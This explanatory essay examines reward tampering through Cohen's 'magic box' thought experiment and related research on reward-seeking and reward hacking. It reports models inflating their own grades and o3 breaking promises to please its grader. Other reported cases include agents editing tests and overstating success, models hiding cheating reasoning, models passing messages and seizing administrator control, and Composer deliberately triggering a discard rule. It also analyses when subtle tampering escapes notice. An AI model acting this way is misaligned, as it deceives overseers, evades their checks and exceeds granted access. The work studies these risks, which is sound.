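Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent values each step's reward at γ times the one before, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A tampering action is always available and always brings a reward of 1. Honest actions bring at most q on average, where q is less than 1. An agent that tampers at every step gets

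1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No policy can do better, since 1 is the highest reward there is. If the agent instead acts honestly once and then does the best it can, it gets at most

q + γ / (1 − γ)

The first amount exceeds the second by 1 − q, which is more than 0, so tampering is strictly better at every step. For example, with q = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, tampering is worth 10, while one honest step followed by tampering is worth at most 9.6. The proof also works for the agent with the box, which doesn't discount its rewards. Over a horizon of H steps, tampering earns a total reward of H, and one honest step reduces that total by at least 1 − q.

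The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. It assumes that the agent can always tamper, which Cohen's agent can ensure only by taking over the world. The lemma also describes the best policy, which training may not find.

To see whether training does find it, Africa and Ting used two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in a sentence. There were three versions of the experiment:

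| Version | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Actual performance |
| Honest | Yes | Actual performance |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Each run used REINFORCE for 500 rounds. When Llama's own grade set the reward for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control version, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Llama had mostly stopped doing the task, but Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while giving itself inflated grades.

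In the Honest version, where their grades had no effect, models still rated their summaries about 0.55 too high. In the Selfgrade version, where the grades set the reward, the gap was about 0.92. So more than half of the inflation on summaries was ordinary overconfidence rather than an effect of the reward. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap in the Selfgrade version was only about 0.20.

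Setting one's own grade is like typing the camera reading into the computer by hand. The experiment shows that a trained agent able to do this may learn to within a few hundred rounds, and that an accurate display elsewhere in the room would make no difference. Turner could accept all of this, because REINFORCE makes high grades more common when they bring reward, whether or not the model has any concept of reward. The experiment can't show that a model would give up honest work that earns reward in order to tamper, because good summaries earned no reward in the Selfgrade version.

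### A tampering action that spoiled the training

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a case in which honest work earned more reward than tampering alone. In one task, an agent on a small grid had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It received a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, and less the longer it took.

Because such a reward comes only at the end, designers often add smaller ones along the way. Metoyer gave the agent three "needs", for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need was a number from 0 to 1 that started at 0.5, grew slowly, and fell when the agent did that activity. The agent's *drive* D was the sum of the squares of its needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent's reward was the amount by which its drive had fallen. In some runs, the agent also had an action that set all its needs to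 zero at once.

However often the agent uses this action, the needs can't pay it more than 0.75. If the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.80 and then to 0.10, the rewards are −0.05 and 0.70, which add up to 0.65, exactly the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. In general,

(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D_0 − D_T ≤ 0.75

An agent that never reaches the goal therefore gets at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer proved that the same limit holds if later rewards count for less. On all 200 grid layouts he checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the tampering action once or twice and still reaching the goal, so the best policy tampers a little and solves the task.

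The trained agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs when the tampering action was available, and in 71 of 80 when it wasn't. In a second task with a different layout, they succeeded in none of 20 runs with the action and in all 20 without it.

Metoyer's measurements show that the trained agents' policies stayed close to random. An agent that picked among its seven actions at random would tamper on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents tampered on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when the needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when the needs grew faster. These results don't support the idea that the agents had become addicted to tampering, and Metoyer concludes that they failed to learn the task.

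The reward formula suggests a reason. Picking up the key when the need for it is 0.5 lowers the drive by 0.25. If the agent cleared its needs 16 steps earlier and they grow by 1/160 per step, the need is only 0.1, and picking up the key lowers the drive by only 0.01. An agent that keeps accidentally clearing its needs therefore shrinks the rewards that would have led it to the door.

Penalizing the agent for each use of the tampering action solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with 0.1 all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep tampering at 0.1. He recorded his predictions before each round of experiments and reports that 9 of his 23 hypotheses failed.

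The reward for reaching the goal was accurate throughout, and the agent couldn't tamper with it. The agent could tamper only with the additional rewards, but that was enough to ruin the training. Designers who put a young agent in a room with the box, the camera and a stack of paper might therefore get an agent that never learns to dig canals, even if digging would bring more reward. However, Metoyer's agents could tamper from the start, and an agent acting at random would have done so about 91 times in a full-length attempt. This is almost the opposite of Turner's argument, in which the button is distant. The agents were also far too simple to understand what tampering did, so their failure is weak evidence of how an agent that understands its camera would decide to act.

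### Whose wishes o3 followed

Large language models can describe how people train them, so researchers can ask whether the models care about their reward. Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. When it rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker and an obedient model behave identically, so the researchers had to find a way to tell them apart.

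The researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They didn't simply tell the model in its instructions that the grader and the developers disagreed, because a capable model might have suspected a test. Like the sheet of paper in the camera example, the documents separate two things that had always gone together, in this case what the model believes the grader rewards and what it believes the developers want.

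Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
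|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on coding style, such as which of two kinds of quotation mark to use. The growing sensitivity was mostly to the grader, since results changed little during training when the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other. This makes it less likely that later versions were just absorbing any new document more thoroughly.

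This is the strongest evidence against a sweeping version of Turner's view, that training on reward never produces an agent that cares about reward. It doesn't contradict his claim, which Højmark and colleagues accept, that a model can earn high reward without thinking about reward. They add that a model may seek reward on tasks that resemble its training and behave differently in ordinary conversation. They also can't tell whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. Cohen considers this distinction unimportant, but it would matter once a model had escaped its grader.

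The developers of a magic box agent would see no such disagreement during normal operation, because the number the agent receives is exactly what they want it to be. An agent like late o3 would look perfectly loyal. The experiment doesn't show that it would go on to cover the camera, since o3 only had to choose which of two wishes to follow and had no chance to alter the grader.

Training on reward doesn't always make a model noticeably more sensitive to its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. It is still unclear why o3 changed and Olmo did not.

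### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for studying such differences. It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training tasks create one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

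A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each rewarded use of a strategy multiplies its strength by 1.01, and training allows 1,000 of these increases. A general strategy, "find out what raises the number and do it", starts at a strength of 1 and gets all 1,000 increases. A local habit, such as digging canals, starts out 1,000 times as strong but gets only the increases from training on its own task.

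| Number of different tasks | Increases for each local habit | Final strength of a local habit | Final strength of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 21 million | 21,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,700 | 21,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,100 | 21,000 |

The habit stays stronger with one task, but with ten the general strategy ends up almost eight times as strong. This calculation depends on the general strategy carrying over fully from one task to the next. The advantage would disappear if an agent had to learn separately in each task that reward is worth pursuing. In *Physics of RL*, too, varied enough training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

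An agent meant to improve the whole world would need extremely varied training, and the box would supply a correct reward for all of it. This suggests the box would be more likely to produce an agent that seeks reward than one that loves canals. But the same training could also favour other motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that leads directly to high scores, and that a family of related goals shares these advantages. Among agents that do seek the number, selection by reward can't favour either those that aim at the box or those that aim at the camera, as long as the camera has a clear view.

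## How real reward signals differ from the box, and what carries over

Nobody can train an AI on the true value of the universe, so developers use substitutes. They ask people to rate a language model's answers, or they train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict those ratings. For code and mathematics they often use an automatic check, such as tests that the code must pass. All of these substitutes have faults that the thought experiment assumes the magic box doesn't have. Cohen's argument matters in practice only if its conclusion still holds for reward signals with those faults.

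### What the box removes

| Difficulty | Human ratings | Learned reward models | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing how good an outcome is | Raters see an answer but not its later effects | They guess when an answer is unlike those in the ratings | They cover only the cases somebody thought of |
| Measuring the wrong thing | Raters may favour long or agreeable answers | They turn quirks in the ratings into targets | Code can pass without solving the problem |
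| Disagreement about values | Somebody has to choose the raters | They merge many opinions into one score | The author of the check decides |
| Deception and pressure | A persuasive answer can mislead a rater | They can't investigate a false claim | An agent with access can edit the tests |
| Delay, noise and cost | Careful ratings are slow and expensive | They need new ratings as the agent changes | Tests of long tasks take time to run |

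Even for a small piece of software, it can be hard to know whether an outcome is good. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training coding agents on problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent is rewarded if its code passes tests based on the original programmers' solution. But what those programmers wanted may depend on conversations the agent can't see, and some tests even require the agent to reproduce a typo from the original code. The team built an AI judge to find tasks whose tests don't match their instructions. Compared with human labels, the judge's best version scored 81 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, so this check on the tests was also unreliable.

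A reward that measures the wrong thing can teach a model odd habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. The company had offered users a "Nerdy" personality and rewarded answers that suited it. In 76 per cent of the datasets OpenAI later examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI noticed the habit in November 2025 and traced it to the reward only some months later. Mentioning goblins would have changed the box's reward only if it made the world better or worse.

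A reward model hides disagreement about values. Many reward models assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting scores for A and B differ by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. They would differ by the same amount if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each chose A 60 per cent of the time. Either way, training pushes the model towards A for everyone, including any minority that strongly prefers B. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count this merging of diverse values into one number among the basic weaknesses of training on human feedback.

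Before OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o in April 2025, users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company sided with the users. Three days after the release it began to withdraw the update, because the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the launch as the wrong call. A better-informed evaluator could have settled the factual part of the dispute. But when people want different things from a chatbot, a developer with better information must still decide whose wishes to reward. The box doesn't resolve such disagreements either, because its designers must choose G before it can display anything.

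An agent can also mislead the person who evaluates it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. A user who believes a false report may reward it, and a rater under pressure may give a high score without believing the report. Neither problem arises with the box, because it measures perfectly how good the universe is.

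Even honest reward signals can be delayed, noisy or hard to obtain. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions. The signal is so noisy that training needs large batches of data. Feedback usually arrives within an hour, but the company expects it to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. Early feedback can also be misleading. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term reactions. Users may enjoy a compliment immediately even if the bad advice that comes with it takes weeks to harm them. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running tests as an important bottleneck in training coding agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds that training on long tasks can stall or collapse when rewards are rare and hard to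 verify. The box supplies a correct number at every step with no extra work, although building a canal, for example, still takes time to raise that number.

The Qwen Team wants a reward signal to be practical to run during training, faithful to what people want, and hard to exploit. It finds that most existing signals have only two of these qualities. Tests are practical and fairly hard to exploit but capture little of what users want. AI judges are practical and more faithful, but a strong model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to exploit but too slow for training. The box has all three qualities up to the point where it displays its measurement.

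### A true reward and an observed one

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give these failures a common mathematical form. Their model is a decision process with states, actions, and probabilities for the next state given the present state and action. Each state s has a true reward, but the agent observes a possibly different one:

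observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

C_s is the *corruption function*. Suppose standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor and gives it a reward of 1. Then C_s turns every true reward into 1 when s is the shower. If nothing is wrong in the kitchen, C_s leaves the true reward there unchanged.

The learner tries to collect as much true reward as possible. Its *regret* is how much less it collects than someone who knew the process in advance could. Everitt and colleagues prove that no learner can do well in all such processes without further assumptions. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

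An example with two possible worlds shows where the half comes from. At each of 100 steps, an agent can either dig canals, for an observed reward of 0.60, or cover its camera, for an observed reward of 1. In world A, both observed rewards are true. In world B, every true reward is 1 minus the observed one, so digging is worth 0.40 and covering the camera is worth 0. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it has to behave the same way in both.

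| Plan | True reward in A | True reward in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dig | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Always cover the camera | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Half of each | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The true rewards in worlds A and B always add up to 100, so whatever the agent gains in one it loses in the other. The best plan limits the agent's regret to 20, half the worst possible regret of 40. Everitt and colleagues prove the general theorem by pairing each process with a mirror image of this kind.

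World B seems absurd because we know something about cameras and canals, but the theorem applies to a learner that knows nothing about how the observed reward relates to the true one. To make progress, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made certain states safe, so that the observed reward there is the true one, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt.

The box amounts to the assumption that every state is safe, but only for half of the route. Split the corruption function into a measurement M_s, which turns the true value into the number on the display, and a delivery D_s, which turns the number on the display into the reward:

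observed reward in s = D_s(M_s(true reward in s))

The box guarantees that M_s(x) = x in every state the agent can reach, but it puts no restriction on D_s. If D_s could be any function, so could the combination, and the theorem would apply to an agent with a magic box exactly as it does to one without. The designers therefore need a further assumption about delivery, for example that the reward is correct whenever the camera has a clear view. A learner that wanted the true reward could use this knowledge to disregard a reading taken while a sheet of paper blocked the camera's view, but an agent that wants the observed reward would have no reason to do so.

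An agent that tries to maximize the true reward can also fail. Everitt and colleagues construct environments where only a few states are corrupt, yet an agent that treats its observed reward purely as evidence of the true reward does almost as badly as possible. It can't distinguish the corrupt states from the others, so it settles in the state that looks best, which may be corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret can approach 0.99 per step.

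Part of the problem is that an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out the reward of a state only by being in it. The robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and gets no evidence that this is wrong. If it could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower, it might learn the truth. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to move between all the states can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a safe state, or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most one state is corrupt, for example, reports from three states are enough, because at least two of them must be right.

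The magic box doesn't meet this condition, since it reports only on the universe as it is. A box that could also evaluate other states would be more useful. While its camera had a clear view, the agent could ask how good the universe would be if it covered the camera and neglected the canals. It would learn that the universe's value would be low, and if it cared about the true value, it would leave the camera alone.

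A cruder protection is to choose at random among the states with high observed rewards. Everitt and colleagues show that if at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, this can keep the average regret to about 0.06 per step. Their calculation assumes that high rewards are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state. The method would give little protection if the agent could create corrupt states itself, for example by printing more sheets of paper.

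### When "misspecified" stops being the right word

Everitt and colleagues use one corruption function for several kinds of error. Their examples include an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while losing every race, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. Cohen's thought experiment separates the two. The boat race designers rewarded something other than winning, which is a failure of measurement and a clear case of misspecification. In the magic box example the measurement is perfect, and Cohen says on Hear This Idea that it would then be "a bit awkward to say that you've misspecified the goal".

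A critic could answer that the designers did misspecify the goal, because they wanted a good world but built an agent that maximises a camera reading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, supports the critic. It defines a substitute reward as unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The display meets this definition because it equals the true value, but the camera reading does not. An agent that covers the camera and abandons the canals raises the reading while the true value falls.

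Cohen can accept this and still deny that the word is useful here. Any reward must reach the agent by some physical route, so an agent able to interfere with that route could make any specification "wrong" in the critic's sense. The usual remedy for misspecification is to think harder about what to reward. That remedy was available in the boat race, where the designers could have rewarded finishing first, but the designers of the box already have the best possible number to reward.

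The distinction also challenges a popular explanation of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues propose that models hack their rewards because developers compress complex human values into simple scores and optimise those scores hard. They describe four levels of hacking. A model may exaggerate superficial features such as length, take shortcuts that earn the same score as real work, exploit a judge's weaknesses, or alter the tests, tools and cameras that supply the score. The box loses nothing that matters to G, so it would remove the first three levels but not the fourth. Lossy compression therefore can't fully explain the fourth.

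### Does a worse evaluator make things worse?

Even if a perfect evaluator doesn't prevent tampering, a worse one might, because its faults could change the result. So could other features of real training that the example leaves out. Scientists often simplify a situation to study one factor, then put the complications back, as Galileo did when he ignored the air in studying falling bodies. The philosopher Ernan McMullin named this method *Galilean idealisation*. How much the complications matter depends on the case. Air slows a cannonball only slightly, but it slows a parachutist enough to save their life.

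The inference does not strictly hold. The agent in the earlier example had a horizon of a million steps and a 90 per cent chance of seizing its camera. With the box, trying was worth 900,000 and honest work 700,000, so the agent would try. If a gullible rater replaces the box and gives 0.95 per step for cheerful, false reports, lying is worth 950,000 and the agent leaves the camera alone. The worse evaluator makes seizing the camera less attractive because it gives the agent an easier way to a high score. The world is no better off, since the agent now neglects the canals.

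We can infer more carefully by checking whether the argument's premises are still true in the new case. This follows the philosopher John Norton's view that thought experiments are arguments in picturesque form. Cohen's six assumptions are about how well the agent thinks, what it believes at the start, and what it can do. None of them requires an accurate display. The accuracy serves to rule out bad measurement as the cause of the problem, so removing it leaves the reasoning about the camera intact. Cohen and Hutter can therefore extend their conclusion beyond the box, as they do in The Conversation. Features of real training can block the conclusion only by making one of the assumptions false or by changing what the agent stands to gain.

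### People who notice

People can notice tampering and withhold the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that this makes reward hacking harder to get away with when a model learns from real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score with no check outside the benchmark, while users who need working code are less likely to accept cheating. Cursor's model, Composer, learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company saw that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

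The Qwen Team had similar success when it removed badly designed tasks and monitored what its agents did during training. Across three versions of a standard coding benchmark, the share of problems that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. In training environments the team had already made harder to exploit, attempts in which the agent tampered with the evaluation software succeeded 41 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for all attempts. Tampering may not have caused the lower success rate, since agents may resort to it when they are already stuck.

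People can withhold reward only for behavior they notice. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7, and tampering earns 1 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does. Tampering then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being noticed is below 30%.

| Action | Chance that people notice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crude tampering | 90% | 0.1 |
| Honest work | – | 0.7 |
| Subtle tampering | 20% | 0.8 |

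Training on these rewards teaches an agent to prefer subtle tampering to honest work, with crude tampering last. Honest work earns the most reward on average only if people also notice more than 30 per cent of the subtle attempts.

Recent experience suggests that this danger is real. Rogero reports that when developers penalise models for thinking openly about cheating, the models can learn to hide those thoughts and keep cheating. He also describes how OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. It closed the gaps and resumed training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Developers have to watch what models do because asking them whether they would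 cheat is unreliable. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models exploited bugs in scoring code even though they disavowed such strategies when asked.

The box makes cheating easier to detect than it is in reality. Its designers could compare the display with the agent's record of rewards, and if one showed 0.60 and the other 1.00, they would know that something had gone wrong between the two. Developers who rely on ratings or tests have no such display, so they have to investigate whether a high score reflects good work or successful cheating. If people with the box would still fail to stop an agent in time, people without it are even less likely to notice the cheating.

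### Short episodes, and no reward after training

Much of today's training consists of short episodes. An agent tries to fix a bug, receives a score and then starts another task. If it cares only about its reward in the present episode, it is myopic in Cohen's sense and has little reason to take over the world.

Short episodes protect much less well against small acts of tampering, and may even encourage them. A far-sighted agent has reason to wait until it can tamper safely, because it would lose all its later rewards if it were caught. An agent that cares only about a single episode has no later rewards to lose, so it can edit a test and collect its score even if people will discover the edit the next day. Once we account for the short horizon of real training, the prediction therefore changes from a rare catastrophe to frequent minor cheating, which is closer to what developers see.

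Developers can also stop giving reward once they release the agent. As Cohen notes, people who use ChatGPT can't enter rewards as they go. An agent that receives no reward has nothing to gain from holding up a sheet of paper. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use in some settings, because they can't correct a mistaken idea of what they are supposed to achieve.

An agent keeps what it has learned after the reward is gone, however. OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors only under the Nerdy personality, but they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it as in answers with it. Cheating can persist too. Rogero cites a report in which METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one set of tasks, during testing rather than training. If training has taught an agent to interfere with its score, it may go on doing so when the score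 no longer affects it.

Training doesn't always end at release, either. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, each trained on users' reactions to the last. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed instruction to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the low reward. The discarding rule worked much like the button for invalid rewards that Cohen imagined, and the model learned to trigger it itself. Cursor solved the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

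### Why success with the box would not transfer

Suppose, contrary to Cohen's prediction, that an agent with the magic box dug canals for decades and never touched its camera. Developers might want to use the same agent with a human rater. The rater would judge from the agent's reports, which the agent could falsify.

| What the agent does | Reward from the box | Reward from the rater |
|---|---|---|
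| Digs canals and reports honestly | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neglects the canals and sends cheerful reports | 0.40 | 0.80 |

An agent that maximises reward and does not care about the channel that delivers it would dig canals when the box supplies the reward and deceive the rater when a rater does. Its motives would be the same in both cases. It would behave well with the box only because lying would gain it nothing, so even decades of good conduct there would not test its honesty.

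Medical trials have a similar asymmetry. A drug that doesn't help patients who take every dose probably won't help those who forget half of them, but a drug that works when taken fully may still fail patients who miss doses. (Even the first inference has exceptions, since someone who skips doses may avoid a harmful side effect, much as the gullible rater avoided a takeover.) Likewise, one failure with the box would refute the claim that accurate evaluation makes an agent safe. A success would show only that this agent is safe when the evaluation is accurate, which no real developer can guarantee.

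The same limit applies to any method that protects the channel. If engineers made the reward always equal the number on the display, they would solve the whole problem for an agent with a magic box, but with a human rater they would only ensure that the agent received the score the rater gave, including the 0.80 for a cheerful lie.
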